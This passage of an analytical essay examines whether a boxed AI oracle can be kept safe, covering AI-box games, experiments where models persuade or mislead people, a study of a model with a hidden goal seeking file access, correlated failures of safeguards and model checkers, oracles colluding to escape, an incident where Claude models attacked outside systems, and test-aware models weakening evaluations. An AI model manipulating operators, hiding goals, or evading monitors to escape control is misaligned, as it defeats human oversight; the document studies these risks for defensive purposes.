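Three wins in five games would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if the players were a random sample, and they were far from one. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine a machine persuading them. Tuxedage chose the highest bidders. Most of the known players came from the small community around LessWrong, whose members may be unusually willing to act on a strange argument. Nobody knows how many games people have played, because gatekeepers who win easily may not report it. One commenter on Datawitch's post suspected this after an easy win.

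Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because a reader who saw the winning argument could say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that", although a different argument might have worked on that reader. But secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether a gatekeeper gave in because of an argument, exhaustion, or a wish to make people take AI risk seriously. A trusted third party could read the log and report only the reason. In one of Tuxedage's games, an earlier opponent did something similar by reading the log and confirming that the players had kept to the rules.

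The gatekeepers also knew that nothing dangerous would get out. One who released the AI still advocated boxing afterwards, so a gatekeeper can lose the game without changing their mind about real machines.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". If the reports are honest, they refute the claim that text alone could never make a determined person give up a resolution, at least when the consequences are imaginary. They cannot show how often this would happen to someone guarding a real machine.

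### Experiments on what people believe

Controlled experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers assign people to conditions at random and keep the transcripts. In an influential early experiment from 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. However, the model was arguing for the truth, so the result shows both that a machine can persuade people and that people can respond to good evidence.

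Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger test, which *Science* published in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statements again. The measure of persuasion was

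average rating after a persuasive conversation − average rating in a control group.

A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points. In a follow-up to the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told models to be as persuasive as they could. Personal details about the participant added less than half a point.

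The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. An oracle would not need to lie to be persuasive, but training it to persuade could unintentionally make it less truthful.

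Skilled people might have persuaded these ordinary participants just as well as the machine did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. The models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had picked the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Professional canvassers did no better. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, about 55 words every 90 seconds, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practiced against it.

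Participants could barely tell when the persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But persuasion also changed what people did at the time. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

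Voting intentions seem harder to move. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

### Following an adviser that is wrong

Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so a shift of 12 points could be an improvement. Quizzes give better evidence about whether readers judge an answer on its merits, because the correct answers are known.

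In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people. Some took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Others earned money for persuading them to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also acted as a persuader. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. When that answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with 55.1% for those Claude was misleading.

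Claude's persuasive advantage over humans was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later question. Participants who saw through one of its false arguments became more suspicious of the rest. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not clearly more persuasive than humans overall, though it was better at misleading people.

Operators who work with an oracle every day may become hard to fool only if they learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning problems with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Those who saw the correct answer after each problem ended up following the always-wrong assistant 21% of the time and the always-right one 67%. Without that feedback, participants followed the always-wrong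 assistant 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

The difference between the two studies may come from the questions. Jones and colleagues deliberately chose hard two-option questions, which people in a pilot study got right only 47% of the time. It is hard to catch an adviser lying about something you don't know. An oracle's operators would usually be in this position, because they have little reason to ask it what they already know.

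These experiments are strong evidence against one part of the premise, that operators judge answers on their merits. Many participants followed bad advice even though the models were older or weaker than today's best and, in Liu and colleagues' quiz, the participants had money at stake.

### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

Getting a trained operator to break a rule is a different task from shifting someone's opinion. People who move from 50 to 62 on a question about transport policy give up nothing, and nobody has told them to resist. An operator has training, colleagues and a job to lose. A commenter on Datawitch's post pointed out that prisoners often try to talk their way past guards and almost always fail. The comparison is fair for persuaders of roughly human ability, the only kind anyone has tested.

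An average shift can still matter at the extremes. Suppose operators' willingness to release the system, on a scale of 100, follows a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, and that anyone above 50 releases it. About one operator in 30,000 would do so. If the oracle moves everyone up by 12 points, about one in 400 would. These numbers are invented, and real resolve may not shift the way opinions do. But the security of a box with many operators depends on the least resistant of them, and an average effect doesn't show how likely that person is to release the system.

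These effects fade, but that doesn't help much either, because an operator needs to be persuaded only for as long as it takes to open the box. SoundLogic changed his mind afterwards, which would have been too late with a real machine.

The experiment closest to this situation is in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), where 120 people made decisions with the help of a model that sometimes had a hidden goal. In one scenario, a coding assistant setting up a website tried to get access to the user's entire home directory, which it did not need. Across four scenarios, people made the decision that served the model's hidden goal 65.4% of the time.

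That figure includes anyone who would have made the same choice without persuasion. The participants were also recruited online and made decisions about imaginary files and money, with no rule against saying yes. The result is therefore weak evidence about a disciplined guard, but much better evidence about ordinary users, whose assistant asks for access to do a job they want done.

### Attachment to a model

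An operator who has grown fond of a system may want to help it without hearing any argument. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested that they had lost a companion or a collaborator, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. Users campaigned again when OpenAI retired it in February 2026. Their attachment helped reverse the first withdrawal, though nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to stay in service.

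Studies have found a clear association between heavier chatbot use and emotional reliance, but they haven't clearly established the cause. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to spend. Heavy use may therefore have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more.

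The same problem affects newer survey results. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026) reported on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. This kind of survey cannot show whether AI companions cause loneliness.

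Attachment is common enough that operators would have to plan for it. A small professional staff might be less prone to it than lonely teenagers, but they would also spend far more time with the machine. Datawitch gave in after about four hours, and asks what it would be like to work an eight-hour shift of this every day.

### Opening the box because it is useful

Operators may also open the box without being persuaded or growing attached to the system, because a system with access is more useful than one without it. The writer Gwern Branwen made this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An AI that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read the advice and act, so it loses to one that acts for itself wherever speed matters. An AI that can act can also choose what to look up, which experiments to run and what to learn from next. This makes it better at answering questions,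 so even people who only want good answers have a reason to give it tools.

The benefits and risks of access also fall on different people. The engineer saves an hour this week by letting her assistant run its own load calculations, but a rare disaster would mostly harm other people.

Competition adds to the pressure on operators to open the box, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom foresaw in their 2012 paper. A company that keeps its model sealed loses customers to one that doesn't. Datawitch remarks that OpenAI and Google gave their models internet access within months of launch, without the models having to persuade anyone.

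Some agents ask the user before they run a command or change a file, which in effect makes every user a gatekeeper. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% as they gained experience.

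A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of all requests. The overall rate doesn't show how often users refuse the harmful ones, which is the measure that matters. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some may have switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. But a person who has approved fifty requests without regretting it has little reason to read the next one closely.

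In practice, the premise that operators will keep the box closed is most likely to fail because opening it is useful. Today's systems already have access to the web, files and email because their makers and users found that access useful. A better argument for keeping the box closed would have to keep outweighing that usefulness, day after day.

### Which precautions help

Narrow questions leave an oracle little room to argue, and experiments give some support for limiting what it can write. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, slowing the AI down and shortening its messages removed its advantage over coached debaters, but it was still as persuasive as they were. Even a bare "yes" can mislead an operator who trusts the oracle.

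Limiting the oracle to one message per question would help somewhat. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, so the limit would remove a little under a third of the effect. Time limits also seem sensible. Datawitch held out for the official two hours and gave in later, and Tuxedage thinks he would have beaten one opponent if the man hadn't had to leave. But Claude's advantage over human persuaders was largest on the first question, so a short exchange is not necessarily safe.

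With several operators, the risk of release depends on whether all of them must agree to open the box or any one of them can open it alone. Suppose each of three operators has a 10% chance of giving in, independently of the others. If all three must agree, the chance of release is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. If any one of them can open the box, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is worse than having a single operator. Yudkowsky suggested both kinds of committee as variants of his game. Operators who read the same persuasive answer are not independent, so the chance that all three agree would be higher than one in 1,000. They would do better to read the answer separately and record their decisions before discussing them.

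It also helps if one engineer reads the oracle's answers and only a colleague who never sees them can grant permissions. The oracle then can't directly address the person it has to persuade. The engineer could still pass on its argument, but in her own words and with time for the colleague to think.

Wachowiak and colleagues added a second model, a "warden", that monitored the conversation and privately advised the user when it detected signs of manipulation. The manipulating model's success rate fell from 65.4% to 30.4%, although the warden was the weaker of the two models. With honest assistants, the warden reduced the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. Some of that loss was harmless, since users who were wary of sharing a folder often offered specific files instead. But a 30.4% success rate is still far too high if a single success can let the model out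 of the box.

Jones and colleagues' results suggest giving operators quick feedback. The engineer could mix in questions whose answers she or a colleague can check the same day. This would expose an adviser that is often wrong, but not one that is wrong only about rust.

Commercial assistants use few of these precautions. They write at length and at full speed for one reader, who can continue the conversation indefinitely. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break during a long session. Many agents ask for permission before risky actions, but users can often turn these requests off, and some businesses let an administrator set the limits. The warden remains a research prototype. The engineer reads her assistant's report alone, late in a long conversation, and she is also the person who can give the assistant the county's files.

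## Whether the safeguards fail independently or together

The engineer who reads the assistant's report also wrote the question, is the only person checking the load calculation, and can give the assistant the county's files. If she is tired or trusts the assistant too much, three of the eight premises could fail at the same time. The overall risk therefore depends on how often each premise fails, whether failures tend to coincide, and whether one failure is enough to cause harm.

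### Backups and requirements

Two safeguards *back each other up* if harm happens only when both fail, as when either of two cables could hold a load. They are *jointly required* if a failure of either one is enough to cause harm, as with two links in a chain.

Suppose five safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently. If any one of them is enough for safety, safety is lost only when all five fail, which has probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the safety argument requires all five to work, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

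A *common cause* is a single factor that makes several safeguards fail at once. Suppose one accounts for a tenth of each safeguard's failures. It then defeats all five together 1% of the time, and otherwise each fails about 9.1% of the time. The chance that all five fail is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091⁵ ≈ 0.01.

That is about a thousand times higher than one in 100,000. More backups hardly help, because three already lower the figure to 1.07% and ten would still leave it at 1%.

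For required premises, correlation lowers the risk, because failures that happen together affect fewer occasions. The same common cause reduces the 41% to about 39%, and if the five premises always failed together, the risk would be 10%. Someone making a case for an oracle may be tempted to assume that the backups fail independently and the required premises fail together, since both assumptions make the risk look smaller, so each assumption needs its own evidence.

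The table sorts the most important pairs of oracle premises.

| Premises | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limited output, operators who resist persuasion | Backups | A one-word answer leaves little room to persuade, and a firm operator ignores persuasion |
| No motive beyond the reward, operators who resist persuasion | Backups | An oracle that does not want to get out has no reason to persuade anyone |
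| Sound checker, trusted inputs | Backups, for proofs | A valid proof stays valid whatever the oracle has read |
| Limited output, no side effects | Jointly required | The limit covers only the answer |
| Limited output, separate episodes | Jointly required | Many short answers add up to a long one |
| Separate episodes, no motive beyond the reward | Jointly required, for the counterfactual oracle | Either a later reward or a wish for freedom can make escape worthwhile |
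| Sound checker, honest questions | Jointly required | The checker compares the answer with the question as written |

Whether one safeguard backs up another also depends on the harm. A limit on output helps operators resist persuasion, but it doesn't prevent a false "yes" to the question about the school bus.

Real designs mix the two structures. Suppose harm can come from a side effect, from a badly put question, or from persuasion that gets past the output limit, the oracle's lack of motive and the operators. If each of these five premises fails 10% of the time, independently, the chance of harm is

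1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1³) ≈ 19.1%.

A fourth backup against persuasion would lower this to 19.0%, while halving the rate of side effects would lower it to 14.6%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the long debate over whether an oracle could persuade people to let it out has focused on a part of the problem that has backups.

A boxed oracle can also enable harm when every premise of the safety argument holds. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI whose advice is equally available to a defender and an attacker, in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. It proves that, in almost all such games, advice that lets the defender work out her best strategy also lets a sufficiently able attacker work out his, because knowing hers reduces his problem to solving linear equations. If a county asks an oracle how to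 schedule patrols to protect a bridge from copper thieves and publishes the answer, the thieves can use it too. The theorem does not apply if only the operators see the advice.

### Programs and models that share mistakes

In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a popular approach to safety-critical software, in which several people write the same program separately and the versions vote on the output. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some inputs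 are harder to handle than others, so programmers who work separately can still make mistakes on the same ones.

Language models also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, models agreed on 42% of shared errors, compared with 13% by chance. Some agreement above chance is expected, because exam writers make wrong options tempting and some answer keys contain errors. But those factors don't easily explain why a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87%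 of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. This is a problem for any plan that relies on better models being better independent checkers.

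Adding more judges helps surprisingly little, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, that is 2.2, and at the same correlation no number of judges could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. When they were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time, though nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct answer to such items is partly a matter of opinion, so the size of the effect may differ for bridge calculations.

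A large group of models can also fail together more often than the correlations between pairs would predict. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted only 2.3%. Chen attributes the excess to something that affects the whole group at once and that pairwise correlations don't capture. However, 17 problems is a small number, and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

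For two checkers, the effect of correlation is easy to calculate. If they are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time if the better checker errs only when the other does.

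They also tested whether pairing models from different families helps. In 15 openly available models, they trained simple "probes" to tell from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. In the 10% and 5% example, the lower correlation would reduce shared errors from about 2.9% to 2.2%. The measured benefit was smaller and unreliable. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs, but with another kind of probe the mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. An operator choosing a second model as a checker should probably pay more attention to its accuracy than to who made it.

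Techniques for making models safe can share weaknesses too. In 2025, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examined which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven such techniques. For instance, a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims threatens several techniques that depend on judging its behavior. Their analysis is conceptual and gives no failure rates, but it shows how to look for a common cause of failure before one occurs.

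### Asking several oracles the same question

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered putting the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. If the operators accept only matching answers, each oracle has to guess what the others will say. The truth is the natural guess because every oracle can work it out alone, whereas there are many possible lies.

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) builds a complete scheme on this idea, with no human judges. Several superintelligences are kept in separate boxes and modify themselves until each can submit a proof that it is aligned, meaning roughly that it has the values people intended. The others evaluate the proof, and those that keep agreeing with one another form a "consistent group". The majority of that group decides what counts as correct, who gains reputation and,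 eventually, who leaves the box.

Negozio compares this to a professor whose students say a flat tire made them miss an exam. The professor separates them and asks each one which tire it was. If two liars each have a 70% chance of naming the same tire and a 10% chance of naming each of the others, they agree 52% of the time. With ten unrelated questions of this kind, the professor would almost always catch them, because they would agree on all ten only about 0.1% of the time (0.52¹⁰).

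Asking oracles more questions guards against chance agreement but not against agreement with a common cause. Two oracles with the goal of escaping might each adopt the rule "approve any proof without an obvious flaw". They would then agree on question after question without communicating, because they follow the same rule, as identical copies of one model do. Negozio replies that oracles different enough from each other could not settle on the same falsehood. He also relies on a conjecture that the opinions of intelligent agents converge on the truth as their intelligence grows. But agents whose reasoning is similar enough to converge on the truth might also converge on a strategy for escaping.

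Both proposals assume that the oracles are different enough from one another. Negozio explicitly leaves out of scope how to create that diversity and how to build a box that works. Results on current models suggest that diversity is hard to obtain, since separate companies have not produced it and greater accuracy seems to reduce it.

A simpler version of the idea, in which people treat disagreement between oracles as an alarm, is still useful. Suppose two oracles with error rates of 5% and 10% answer yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the second exposes 90% of the first one's mistakes by disagreeing. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, it exposes about 56%. Even then, the second oracle is well worth having if the engineer investigates every disagreement and doesn't treat agreement as proof.

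She can also find some of the shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true one as well. The check catches those 6, but it can't distinguish the other 4 from cases where both models are right. A model trained to be consistent contradicts itself less often, so the check misses more of its errors.

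### One mistake that weakened several safeguards

These experiments concern answers, but safeguards can also fail together because of whoever sets up the box. For example, a set-up error let Claude models break into outside systems four times. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four cases come from exercises built by the same partner. As is standard in such exercises, the models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's released models. Their instructions described everything as a simulation.

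The network was not actually closed, and that one error undermined all three safeguards: the network's isolation, filters against misuse, and the model's own reluctance to attack a real company. It was presumably safe to leave out the filters, and true to call the exercise a simulation, only if the network was closed.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity, which suggests such a combination is rare across everything the company runs. The result is less reassuring about the exercises, where the same arrangement removed several protections every time.

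### Capability as a common cause

The most worrying common cause of failure is a more capable oracle, because greater capability makes many of the safeguards more likely to fail at once. The safeguards may be holding today only because current models are not very good at defeating them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case about misaligned models as a series of claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means an ability to do harm unnoticed. Later claims are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that, if it exists, Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Both later claims are much weaker if the first is wrong, because a model with strong covert capabilities could pass the alignment tests and also get past the monitors.

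Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July 2026 was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their conclusions are informed judgments based on a fairly light review that relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

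If models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, the margin of safety shrinks with each more capable model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's researchers also report that such capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

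Not knowing how capable an oracle is can link safeguards that are otherwise independent. Suppose three backups each fail 1% of the time against a weak oracle and 50% of the time against a strong one, and there is a one in ten chance that the oracle is strong. On average, each backup fails 5.9% of the time. Multiplying three such rates gives about one in 4,900. The correct figure is

0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ ≈ 1.25%,

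or one in 80. Operators who had tested the backups only against a weak oracle would have calculated one in a million.

Greater capability affects the eight premises differently. The premise that operators can resist persuasion is probably the most vulnerable to it. Machines have already out-argued elite debaters, and nothing comparable is making people harder to persuade. A more capable oracle is also more useful, which gives operators better reasons to connect it to other systems.

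A hard limit on output does not weaken as the oracle becomes more intelligent. A five-bit limit always allows only 32 possible messages. A stronger oracle could choose among them more shrewdly, though, and its owners would be more tempted to raise the limit.

Resetting the oracle after each question also erases a strong oracle's memory as completely as a weak one's. But a strong oracle depends less on memory, because it could better infer what its predecessor did or predict what its copies will do.

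The premise of no side effects depends on software, as does a formal checker, and stronger models are better at finding flaws in both. For example, two Lean checkers wrongly accepted one AI-assisted proof. But defenders can use the same skill to search for flaws before they switch the oracle on, so small, carefully specified programs will probably become safer.

Large operating systems are harder to secure, because the oracle needs only one serious flaw that the defenders missed.

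Outside mathematics, the effect of a stronger oracle on checking depends on whether its errors are honest. Suppose a weak oracle is wrong 10% of the time and a reader catches 90% of its errors, so 1% of all its answers are wrong and go unnoticed. A stronger oracle is wrong only 1% of the time, but its errors are subtler and the reader catches only 30% of them, so 0.7% of its answers are wrong and go unnoticed, a slight improvement. But if the oracle is trying to deceive the reader, a given lie from the stronger oracle succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 10% for the weak one.

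It may become easier to ensure that inputs are trustworthy and questions are honest. Newer models are better at resisting hidden instructions, and the best ones are less likely to offer bogus proofs of false theorems. But attackers will also have better models, and improving the oracle won't make a user want the truth if he would rather hear something else.

Greater capability makes an oracle's goals harder to discover, though it does not determine them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were. It saw a risk that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. An oracle that recognizes tests can distort the evidence about several safeguards at once, because operators estimate most failure rates by testing.

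One way around this is to have skilled people attack the safeguards as stand-ins for a future model. According to a June progress report from METR (2026), a human tester beat the monitors, which METR judged would be very hard for the models of the time.
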